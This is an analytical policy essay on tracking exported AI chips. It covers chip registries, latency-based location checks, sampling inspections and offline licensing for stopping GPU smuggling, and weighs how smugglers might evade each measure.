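In its first sale, the H200 passes from Nvidia to a server builder and then to the buyer in Singapore. If each seller remains the registered holder until the buyer accepts the transfer, the seller has a reason to pursue the buyer's confirmation, and a seller who invents a customer never receives it. A front company passes this check easily because it exists and takes delivery. In 2024, CNAS described a case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips from a reseller. Both sides could have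 confirmed that sale truthfully. A visit to the buyer's premises, which CNAS had suggested for large orders, has a better chance of exposing such a company.

*Installation.* The operator in Johor switches the server on, and the verifier challenges the GPU and runs a location check. Smugglers can show inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real ones are elsewhere, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, but a replica would fail the challenge because it has no key. Since servers may stay in their boxes for months, the registry also needs a status for chips received but not yet installed, with a deadline for the buyer to install them or explain the delay.

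*Resale.* Two years later the owner sells the server to a company in Indonesia, and both companies report the sale. Indonesia is one of five countries for which BIS began requiring licences in November 2026, so the registry should hold the transfer as pending until someone enters a licence number or an exemption. These steps don't stop an illegal sale, because neither party has any reason to report it. The registry still lists the old owner, and the entry looks normal until the chip misses a check. A takeover of the company that owns the server can go unrecorded just as easily.

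A chip can legitimately leave its site because it was sent for repair, lost or scrapped, so an owner could claim any of these to hide that a chip has gone to China. A broken GPU can't sign a challenge, so the repair centre or recycler has to receive it, read its serial number and look for signs of tampering. The registry should keep the keys of scrapped chips permanently, because if a chip reported as scrapped later signs a challenge, either the report was false or somebody has extracted the key.

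Shavit proposes that governments investigate when one owner loses many chips. A careful smuggler would report only a few lost chips at a time, so BIS would need to add up the losses over several years and across companies under the same parent.

### The upkeep of 10,000 entries

Chips fail often enough that a registry would need regular updates. Nvidia's specification for the A100 implies that about 0.9 percent fail each year, but CNAS judged this rate too low for heavily used chips. GPUs in the Titan supercomputer were specified to run for 16 years between failures but ran for only about three. CNAS applied the same fivefold gap to the A100 and estimated that about 5 percent would fail each year.

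If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a cluster of 10,000 loses 500. The operator has to update the registry entries for those 500 and assign 500 replacements to the site, which comes to about three updates a day. This estimate is rough, since the lowest failure rate in the CNAS paper, 0.67 percent, would mean 67 failures a year, and the rate on Titan, about 28 percent, would mean 2,800.

One data centre can manage three updates a day. But CNAS expected the stock of exported controlled chips to reach 10 million, and at the same failure rate, 500,000 of those would fail every year. BIS has fewer than 600 employees for all its work, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, so there would be more than 800 failed chips a year per employee. Updates would have to come directly from the software operators use to manage repairs, and officials would review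 only the exceptions.

Honest mistakes would build up too. If technicians forgot to report 2 percent of failed chips, the 10,000-chip cluster would have ten more wrong entries every year.

A dishonest operator could also hide sales among its reported failures. If 400 chips fail and the operator reports 500, it can sell 100 working chips and still show an ordinary failure rate. BIS couldn't detect this from the totals, so it would have to require owners to send back the chips they report as failed, or at least a random sample of them.

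### Die, module, server or rack

The registry also needs a standard unit to record. The identity key is on the die, but a technician replaces a module, the board that carries the GPU and its memory. Buyers usually order servers, often with eight GPUs each, and some of Nvidia's newer systems fill a rack with 72 GPUs. The export rules cover all these levels, including integrated circuits as well as the computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them.

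Registering whole servers would take less paperwork but would miss the theft of GPUs from inside them. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If someone removed one GPU from each, 1,250 GPUs would be gone and every server would still be at its address. Registering dies would list each Nvidia B200 twice, because it has two dies in one package, which software treats as a single GPU.

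The most practical unit to register is the GPU that answers a challenge, because the verifier can check it directly. Each entry can then list the module, server and rack that contain the GPU. A buyer of 100 eight-GPU servers would file one report with 800 key hashes attached. If a technician later moved a GPU to another server, only the server field would change.

Some proposals would track large clusters of chips. The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked BIS to create a registry of large aggregations of advanced chips within the United States. Around the same time, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on any American computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough networking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about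 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. A list of such clusters would show who could train a very large model, but it would be of little use for tracing smuggled chips, because the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have made up about a fortieth of one reportable cluster.

### Which chips need an entry

The simplest threshold would be the one in the export rules, so that every chip that needs a licence also needs an entry. But the rules have covered some consumer graphics cards, and a registry that included these would collect the names and addresses of people who play video games. Shavit left consumer graphics cards out for this reason and would also exempt the few individuals who buy data-centre chips.

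Data-centre chips are difficult to distinguish cleanly from consumer ones. In CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), Fist and Grunewald told BIS that this problem is "to some extent intractable". They also pointed out that developers can train specialised models, for example to predict protein sequences or generate code, on tens to hundreds of controlled chips, or fairly cheaply on gaming cards. A registry of data-centre chips would therefore miss much of the hardware used for these smaller models, although it would cover the hardware used for the largest ones.

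Exempting small purchases would create another gap. To reduce the burden of inspections, CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, so long as these remained a small part of the market. But a smuggler could collect 10,000 chips in 1,250 such purchases, and buying small lots through shell companies is one of the two smuggling routes CNAS modeled. Small buyers could still be required to register, even if they were spared most inspections.

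Thresholds also change. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy for chips up to the level of the H200, and a later administration could tighten it again. A maker can enrol a chip cheaply while it is on the test bench, but five years later the chip may be impossible to find. It would be safer to enrol every data-centre accelerator at the factory and set which owners must report, and how often, according to the rules in force at the time.

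### Maker, agency or both

Nvidia could start a registry sooner than anyone else, since it has the keys, issues the certificates and runs the revocation service. But it earns money on chips that later reach China, and thorough records could drive away customers. BIS already depends on companies with similar conflicts of interest. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS can't reliably check two things exporters must certify: that their sales to China won't delay American orders, and that they won't take foundry capacity from American customers. Nvidia can also set conditions for its direct customers by contract, but it can't compel second-hand buyers abroad to tell it anything. And cloud companies that design rival chips would dislike giving Nvidia a list of their sites.

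BIS could demand reports from every maker and owner under its jurisdiction, compare them with its licences and punish false reporting. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would authorise the Commerce Secretary to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, according to BISI. The main objection is that BIS may lack the capacity to run a registry. It has a budget of just under $200 million for all the civilian goods with military uses that it controls. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2023 that its analysts couldn't use American trade data to see where controlled goods were going, because the trade data and the export controls categorised products differently. A central database with the address of every advanced AI chip would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

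In a third arrangement, the maker keeps the records and the agency can query them. An investigator could use a serial number to look up a chip's last owner and last valid check, or request a list of every GPU in Malaysia that has not responded to a check for 90 days. BIS would not have to run a large technical system, and Nvidia would keep the keys it already has.

Nvidia could leave entries out of its answer to BIS, and a query about one customer would reveal to Nvidia whom BIS suspected. BIS could avoid revealing its suspicions by requesting records in bulk. To detect omissions, it needs figures from other sources, such as the foundry's production counts and BIS's own export licences. If exporters had reported shipping all 50,000 GPUs that BIS licensed for Malaysia, but Nvidia's records showed only 48,000 going there, BIS would know to ask about the other 2,000. Second-hand owners should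 report to BIS directly, because many have no dealings with Nvidia.

The third arrangement looks the most workable with those additions, since each party would keep the records it can best obtain. It needs the additions because it would otherwise amount to trusting the maker.

Governments have begun to collect other pieces of the same information. Under the November 2026 rule, American-headquartered companies that receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil don't need a licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The H200 in Johor could therefore appear in Nvidia's key records, an American monthly report and a Malaysian disclosure. Officials could match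 the three records only if they all identified the chip in the same way, for example by the hash of its public key.

### What a blockchain would add

Some proposals would put the registry on a blockchain, a list of records that many parties copy and in which each new record includes a hash of the one before. Ramiah and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, suggested blockchain-based serial numbers for a global registry of computing hardware.

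In a toy version, a chip has had three owners, with the codes 5, 8 and 3. Starting from zero, the keeper multiplies the previous check number by 10, adds the next owner's code, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The check numbers are 5, 58 and 1. If someone later changes the first owner's code from 5 to 6, the check numbers become 6, 68 and 4, and anybody who kept a copy of the original final number can see that the history has changed. With numbers this small, a forger could easily find a different history that also ends in 1. A real hash function prevents this.

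Having several copies of the registry protects against a dishonest keeper. If Nvidia learned of an investigation and backdated a transfer to make a customer look innocent, the other copies would expose the change.

But the false reports most useful to a smuggler are false from the start. A front company in Johor can sign for 100 servers that are on their way to Shenzhen, and the blockchain will preserve the false statement. A blockchain works better for cryptocurrency because a bitcoin exists only as a ledger entry, so nobody can move one without changing the record. Someone can carry a GPU across a border while its entry stays the same. Only a signed answer from the chip, a location check or an inspection can show that the entry is wrong.

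BIS could get most of a blockchain's protection against tampering more cheaply by having Nvidia send it a single hash of the whole registry every evening. If BIS later suspected tampering, it could ask for the records as they stood on a given day, hash them and compare the result with the hash Nvidia sent that day. Two organisations can do this without a shared ledger, and neither has to show its records to competitors. A blockchain makes more sense when several governments need the same registry and none will let another run it.

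## When does a missing or misplaced chip count as evidence of diversion?

A registry can list an H200 in Johor long after someone has flown it to Shenzhen. An agency that suspects this can time the chip's signed responses or send an inspector, and it may notice that the chip has stopped responding. A fast response shows that the chip is close to whoever timed it, but a missing response has many innocent explanations, so the agency has to judge how much suspicion it justifies.

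### How delay limits distance

The servers that time a chip's signed answers from known sites are called landmarks. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In t milliseconds a signal can travel at most 200t kilometres there and back, which limits the chip's distance from the landmark:

distance ≤ 100t km

An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels through fibre. The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres assumed the speed of light in a vacuum, which is safer because a smuggler might use a faster radio or satellite link. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. But its trials with real network delays suggested that, under the vacuum limit, chips would often answer too slowly to prove they were nearby, perhaps more than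 half the time.

BIS can show that a chip isn't in China without knowing exactly where it is. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A signal from Singapore needs at least 20 milliseconds to get to Hainan and back in fibre, or 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a GPU supposedly in Johor responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

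Location checks are harder in South Korea, because Seoul is only about 600 kilometres from the Chinese port of Qingdao. The time limit there would be 6 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre, or 4 at its speed in a vacuum. According to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), the links at the edge of the network add about 5 milliseconds, so a lawful chip in Seoul might fail a check from a landmark in the same city. IAPS therefore suggests a few landmarks for each distant continent, but about one per major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

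### Several landmarks and the time spent signing

Each landmark limits the chip's possible location to a circle, and combining several landmarks narrows the area to where their circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometres apart, and a chip answers one in 4 milliseconds and the other in 7. The chip is within 400 kilometres of the first and 700 kilometres of the second, so it must be in a lens-shaped area 100 kilometres wide and about 440 kilometres long. A third landmark off to one side could rule out part of that area.

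This calculation assumes that the chip answers instantly. Every millisecond it spends signing is counted as travel time and adds 100 kilometres to the radius of each circle. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the same chip answers in 6 and 9 milliseconds, and the lens grows to 500 kilometres wide and nearly 1,100 long.

The verifier could subtract the signing time if it knew it. The LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* guesses that signing either takes less than a millisecond or always takes the same time. But an owner who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to hide extra distance. So the verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time any chip of that model could take to sign.

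Variation in a chip's running time can hide a much longer move when the chip has more work to do. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a GPU by tiny hardware differences instead of its key, using a test program that takes about 2.9 seconds to run. A 1 percent variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres.

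Engineers can avoid most of this by keeping the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark first agree on a secret. The chip answers the timed challenge with a very quick operation on that secret, then signs a record of the exchange afterwards. This requires custom firmware, and the secret has to stay inside the chip, as the identity key does.

### Relays, fast cables and deliberate delay

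A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer at the registered site in Johor and run the GPU in Shenzhen. When the Singapore landmark sends a challenge, the computer doesn't have the key to sign it, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. That round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the signed answer misses the 13-millisecond limit.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can easily route location pings through proxies or disable them. A proxy would defeat a system that looked up the chip's network address. But it can't make the chip seem closer to the landmark, because forwarding only adds delay, unless someone has extracted the key and given it to the computer in Johor. Hoefer is right that an owner can disable the pings, in which case the verifier gets no answer.

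Faster cables help a smuggler only if the verifier relies on typical internet speeds. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a longer delay doesn't always mean a greater distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A smuggler with dark fibre, a private line in an otherwise unused cable, could respond far faster than these averages and appear much closer. IAPS estimates that a line covering the roughly 100 kilometres between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Light travels no faster in dark fibre than in other ordinary fibre, so the limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time still holds.

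A chip's owner can add network delay much more easily than remove it. Some methods estimate a chip's most likely location from past network delays, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine such estimates from several landmarks. An owner can mislead these methods by slowing the chip's replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites attacks that moved the estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. The distance limit is more robust because added delay only makes the circles larger. A hacked landmark is more dangerous because it can report a falsely short time. BIS would therefore want several landmarks to agree and none of them to be in China.

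IAPS would set a hard time limit for answers. If an answer arrives later than that, the verifier can't rule out a forbidden location. An article in AI Frontiers goes further and suggests that a very slow answer could be a red flag, because the chip might then be anywhere in the world. But lawful owners may also have reasons to add delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a device could slow its answers until they only just show that it is in the permitted region, which would keep its exact location private. A slow answer is therefore suspicious only if it misses the limit, and even then a congested network could be the cause.

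The strongest evidence that a chip is misplaced is a fast reply to a landmark in the wrong region. If a GPU registered in Johor replied to a landmark in Hong Kong within 3 milliseconds, it would have to be within 300 kilometres of Hong Kong and more than 2,000 kilometres from its registered site. A competent smuggler would block the reply, so this test would mostly catch careless buyers and honest owners who had forgotten to report a move. Investigators would also have to check the chip's licence.

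### Tests of the location check

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. Transformer gives no figure for the error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the H100 prototype as "rudimentary".

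Alpay and Alpay (2026) reported more detailed results in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPU servers and measured network delays between each server and landmarks at known sites. They tested whether the circles calculated from these delays included the data centre's claimed location and excluded decoy cities.

| Server | Landmarks used | Smallest circle (radius) | Result for the claimed site | Decoys |
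|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | accepted | rejected nine, accepted Reykjavik |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | rejected all 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | rejected all 11 |

In the Sofia test, the area was as large as a continent. The later tests used many more landmarks, and the one closest to the B200 got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79-kilometre circle. For the B200, Alpay and Alpay also discarded a 169th landmark that reported an impossibly short time, probably because its operator had registered the wrong location. Accuracy depended mainly on how close the nearest reliable landmark was. The V100 had no reliable landmark nearby, so its circle was almost four times as wide.

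These figures are probably better than an export check would achieve. The landmarks for the B200 timed responses from an open network port on the server rather than a signed answer from the GPU, so the results include no signing time. A relay could also have responded in the server's place. The errors are measured from the data centre's claimed site, which Alpay and Alpay assumed was correct.

The results are still good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Other work on delay-based location has reached similar accuracy. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locating internet addresses to within 100 kilometres across much of the area it covered. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays to Nvidia's own servers, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services.

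Supporters and opponents of a legal requirement disagree about how much more testing it needs. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points to the H100 prototypes, while trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" first. The prototypes show that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but not how many lawful chips would fail the check in ordinary use, which BIS would need to know to interpret failures.

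There is also little evidence of how well the check works against someone trying to defeat it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces a test in which an independent team will attack claims about where two eight-GPU H100 servers are running. The company, which develops verification technology, promises to publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

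Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. They expect the system could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

### What silence is worth

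A chip that doesn't check in may have been diverted to China, or it may be boxed, under repair or offline for another lawful reason. How strongly a missed check-in suggests diversion depends on how often lawfully held chips miss check-ins and how many chips smugglers have diverted.

The figures in this example are assumed. Of 100,000 registered chips, 2 percent are diverted. On a given day, 10 percent of the lawful chips and 95 percent of the diverted ones do not respond.

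| | Diverted | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1,900 | 9,800 | 11,700 |
| Answer in time | 100 | 88,200 | 88,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Nearly all diverted chips are silent, but so are a tenth of lawful chips. Because lawful chips are far more numerous, only about 16 percent of silent chips are diverted. An agency that treated silence as proof of diversion would be wrong about five times out of six.

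Inspectors can still use silence to decide which chips to look for. If they chose chips at random, 2 percent would turn out to be diverted, and choosing only from the silent chips would raise that share eightfold. They would also miss the 100 diverted chips that respond in time, such as those resold to a blacklisted company in Malaysia without being moved far.

BIS could get more out of silence by reducing the number of lawful chips that don't answer:

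| Share of lawful chips that are silent | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 66% |

Installation deadlines and repeated attempts would help, and operators could also report planned maintenance in advance. These measures would take little work compared with inspecting thousands of lawful chips, but they would also give smugglers new excuses, so BIS would have to check a sample of the reported reasons.

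A second missed check usually adds less evidence of diversion than the first, because both often have the same cause. If missed checks were independent, two in a row would raise the diverted share from 16 to about 65 percent. But a GPU that is in a box on Monday will usually still be there on Tuesday, so a second missed check a day later adds very little. One three months later is more informative, because most repairs and network faults should be over by then.

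If 2,400 GPUs at one site stop reporting on the same afternoon, the cause may be a power cut, so an investigator shouldn't count them as 2,400 separate pieces of evidence. If the power comes back and only 1,800 start reporting again, the other 600 are worth investigating.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

An inspector doesn't have to find every chip at a data centre. Suppose 5 percent of a site's declared chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 60 of them, chosen at random. The chance that a particular choice is present is 0.95, so the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap with this probability:

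1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the site hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 chips are enough for a cluster of 10,000 or 100,000. Detecting a smaller theft takes a bigger sample. If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who samples 60 has a 45 percent chance of finding a gap and would need to sample about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the chips and the operator learns which ones too late to bring them back. The inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be there, which a registry would provide. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now, and that US record-keeping rules don't require most data centres to keep inventory logs.

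Because smugglers can copy serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking these first and then making a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. The inspector would have to connect to each of the 60 GPUs directly, because the site's network could forward the inspector's challenge to a GPU elsewhere.

A missing chip may reflect a registry mistake rather than diversion. Suppose an honest operator has forgotten to update 0.5 percent of its entries. In a sample of 60, at least one chip would appear to be missing about 26 percent of the time. If BIS investigated further only when two or more chips were missing, false alarms at honest sites would fall to about 4 percent, but the chance of catching a site with 5 percent of its chips missing would also fall, from 95 to 81 percent. A better response to a single missing chip is to ask for the repair record and take a second, larger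 sample.

Inspections are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would check chip locations continuously and send inspectors mainly when something looks wrong. They also propose video inspections, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera and asks them to hold up a code. These cost less than a visit, but AI-generated video could show chips in a room that is actually empty.

They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Failure to send a chip would lead to an investigation or an on-site inspection. They argue that this would add little to the work data centres already do, citing a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it examined the chip.

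The deadline is the weak point, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, but a smuggler could carry the GPU to Malaysia by hand and give it to the courier there. This works for one chip but would be difficult for a smuggler who has sold 2,000 chips to buyers across China and has to get back whichever ones BIS names. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff, plus compatible servers if they wanted to challenge the chips' keys.

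### Penalties for silence

BIS can penalise a buyer without proving diversion if failing to account for a chip is an offence in itself. An export licence could require the buyer to have each chip respond to a check every month or to offer an inspection instead. If the buyer did neither by the deadline, BIS could penalise it for failing to report without having to show that the chip was in China, just as a tax office can fine someone for not filing a return whether or not any tax is due.

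Such terms would have the most effect on companies with something to lose. IAPS distinguishes between attackers who are very averse to getting caught, those who will spend substantial resources but still hope to avoid discovery, and those who don't care about discovery. A large cloud company in Singapore would probably comply. A shell company that exists for one order could ignore the fine and close down, and the Chinese company that bought the chips from it never accepted the licence terms.

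The burden also falls mostly on honest owners. Hoefer expects that legitimate companies would spend time and money on unproven tracking systems and on reporting false positives, while sophisticated smuggling networks would carry on. In the assumed example above, 9,800 lawful chips are silent on a given day, so a rule without a grace period would produce thousands of pointless violations. Chips on isolated networks would need scheduled inspections instead of online checks, because owners disconnect these networks on purpose, often for security.

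Nvidia could also refuse support or further sales to customers whose chips stop responding. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) similarly suggests requiring owners to install new firmware to keep their warranty, or to keep a status under which BIS normally approves their future purchases. The threat of losing future supply could work well against a front company that runs a real cloud business and wants to order the next generation of GPUs.

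It would have much less effect on someone who has already moved the chips. A buyer in Shenzhen with a smuggled H100 probably can't send it to Nvidia for repair anyway, and a smuggler can place the next order through a new company. Nvidia would also be punishing its own customers, some of them for a broken network connection, and it might be slow to cut off a large customer. BIS would therefore have to set the rules for when Nvidia must stop selling, and give the customer a way to appeal.

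### Chips that need a renewed licence

Fines and lost sales affect companies, but they don't stop a smuggled chip from working. Petrie's paper describes a remedy called offline licensing, in which a chip would work only if its owner regularly gave it a new digital licence from a regulator.

Each licence is a small file with a device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a processor works. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The process then runs as follows:

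1. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, it looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key in its firmware.
3. It permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

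Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email or through a website and copy them onto an isolated network. If an inspection finds that chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and the chips stop working when their current licences run out.

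Offline licensing alone doesn't show where a chip is. A front company in Johor could keep applying for licences and send the files to Shenzhen, where the chips would accept them. To prevent this, the regulator would have to withhold each renewal until the chip had passed a location check or an inspection. A chip that didn't respond would then automatically stop working once its licence expired.

Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The H100 seemed to have the necessary security features, including rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that the scheme might need new chips. A flaw in a single firmware version could also let owners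 bypass the licences indefinitely by never installing the fix.

Recording used licences is also difficult. The most secure place to record them is in the chip's fuses, but Petrie thought there might be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and weekly licences would run out in less than two years. With three-month licences, the bits would last 25 years, but a smuggled chip could run for up to three months after the regulator cut it off. Owners might also stockpile licences, so the regulator would want proof that a chip had used its last one before issuing more.

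Offline licensing is hardest to extend to chips that are already abroad, because their owners would have to install the new firmware and smugglers have good reason not to. It would therefore mainly affect chips that Nvidia sells with the firmware already installed and older versions blocked.

The most serious objection is the harm a mistake could do. If the regulator in the assumed example refused to renew the licence of any silent chip, it would disable about five lawful GPUs for each diverted one. An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and a regulator that lost access to its own key could halt lawful data centres. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which would make theft harder but give each regulator more power to delay renewals. Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that an American agency can stop. *China Accuses Nvidia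 of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about claims of remote shutdown. To limit the damage from errors, a regulator could give silent chips one or two short renewals while inspectors visited the site, and refuse further licences only for chips that the owner couldn't produce.

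## Can a chip's identity be copied or moved?

A signed answer identifies a GPU only if nothing else can sign with that GPU's key. No maker can guarantee this against an owner with enough time and money, though supporters of location checks sometimes treat it as certain. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-published by a company that sells location checks, calls the key "unextractable". The important questions for export control are how much it costs to copy one key and whether someone who has done it once can cheaply do it thousands of times.

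### What a copied key does to the location check

Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from an H200 registered in Johor, copies it to an ordinary computer there and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. When the landmark in Singapore sends a challenge, the computer signs it and replies within a few milliseconds. The signature is valid and the short delay proves that the key is near Singapore, but the GPU is in China. Tee and Happel developed their hardware fingerprint because of this weakness.

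One computer could hold thousands of keys, so a front company could ship a data centre's GPUs elsewhere and still answer for all of them. Silence would then no longer help inspectors find diverted chips. In the earlier assumed example, 2,000 of 100,000 chips were diverted, and 95 percent of those were silent. If copied keys answered for all 2,000 as reliably as lawful chips do, 200 diverted chips and 9,800 lawful ones would be silent on a given day. Only 2 percent of the silent chips would be diverted, so inspectors would do no better by checking those than by choosing chips at random.

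As long as BIS does little about chips that don't respond, a smuggler will ignore the challenge rather than go to the trouble of copying the key.

### The price for one chip and for thousands

Someone who owns a chip can work on it in private for months. Researchers have used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors that they physically held, according to SC Media. Both companies exclude such attacks from what their protections cover, and Nvidia does the same for sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs. These attacks don't show that anyone can read the key in an H100, which is a different kind of chip. Gu and colleagues note that modern GPUs have dense, multi-layer packaging, and that probing inside has a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon.

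That risk matters more to a smuggler than to a researcher, because the smuggler wants to sell the GPU afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a smuggler has 2,400 GPUs worth $30,000 each and spends $2 million developing a method. Laboratory work would add $1,000 per GPU, while reusing a software flaw would cost almost nothing.

| Method | GPUs destroyed | Total cost, including lost GPUs | Cost per surviving GPU |
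|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 20% | $18.8 million | about $9,800 |
| Laboratory work | 2% | $5.8 million | about $2,500 |
| Software flaw | none | $2 million | about $830 |

Any of these methods would cost at least $2 million for a single GPU, too much to be worthwhile. For 2,400 GPUs, the cost depends mainly on how many the work destroys. Giving every chip a different key forces the smuggler to repeat the laboratory work for each one, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that can be exploited on every chip.

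In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for security hardware on AI accelerators, Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best protective enclosures now available. They find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. BIS would need that figure most, because a state that could open only ten GPUs a month would learn a lot about them but barely affect the smuggling totals.

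The protection a chip needs also depends on who is likely to attack it. IAPS considers basic security enough against companies that are very averse to getting caught. It wants "exceptionally secure" hardware or software against large international companies that would attack in secret, and provable security against attackers who don't care if they are discovered. The H100's Level 2 validation for physical security falls well short of what IAPS wants against the large companies.

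### Leaks where keys are issued

A thief can copy keys at the factory without opening any chips. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an article on making secure processors, reports that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during manufacture. If a factory generated each key outside the chip, made 1,000 chips a day and failed to notice an intruder for 90 days, the intruder could copy 90,000 keys. A flaw in how a maker generates keys could be just as damaging. Estonian officials learned of such a flaw in their country's identity cards in 2017.

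The maker can reduce this risk by having each chip generate part of its own secret. The factory's records then contain only public keys, and a thief who copied them couldn't sign anything. Changing those records would be more dangerous than copying them. According to Flashbots, the service that checks attestations relies on a database of public keys collected during manufacture, so an intruder who could add keys to it could get the service to accept attestations from chips that don't exist.

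A registry would limit the damage if someone stole a factory's certificate-signing key. The thief could give a fake device a valid certificate, but the hash of the device's key would not match any entry in the registry. To get around this, the thief would also have to add an entry, and the registry would then list more GPUs than the packaging company had produced.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether Nvidia handles its secrets safely. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a study of attestation on rented H100 servers, found that nobody outside the companies can verify some of the firmware on which trust in the system depends. It also criticised the concentration of trust in the vendors that sign the attestation statements. BIS would therefore learn of a leak from Nvidia, from an informant, or from the discovery of stolen keys in use.

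### Security parts that come off

If the identity key is in a security chip separate from the GPU, a smuggler doesn't have to copy it. A technician can leave the security chip running in Johor and send the GPU to Shenzhen. This takes ordinary repair skills, so the cost per GPU is about the same for one GPU as for a thousand.

Petrie and Aarne consider security hardware inside the main chip the strongest option, because signals that never leave the silicon are much harder to alter. The foundry also makes it in the same step as the processor, so nobody can divert processors before the security part is added. But they estimate that makers might need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

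A part added to existing accelerators would be ready sooner than one built into the die, but it would be easier to separate from the accelerator. Ansari notes that a separate security processor is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have identity keys on the die, so the choice between an added part and a built-in one mainly affects other makers' chips and any new functions, such as a faster location check.

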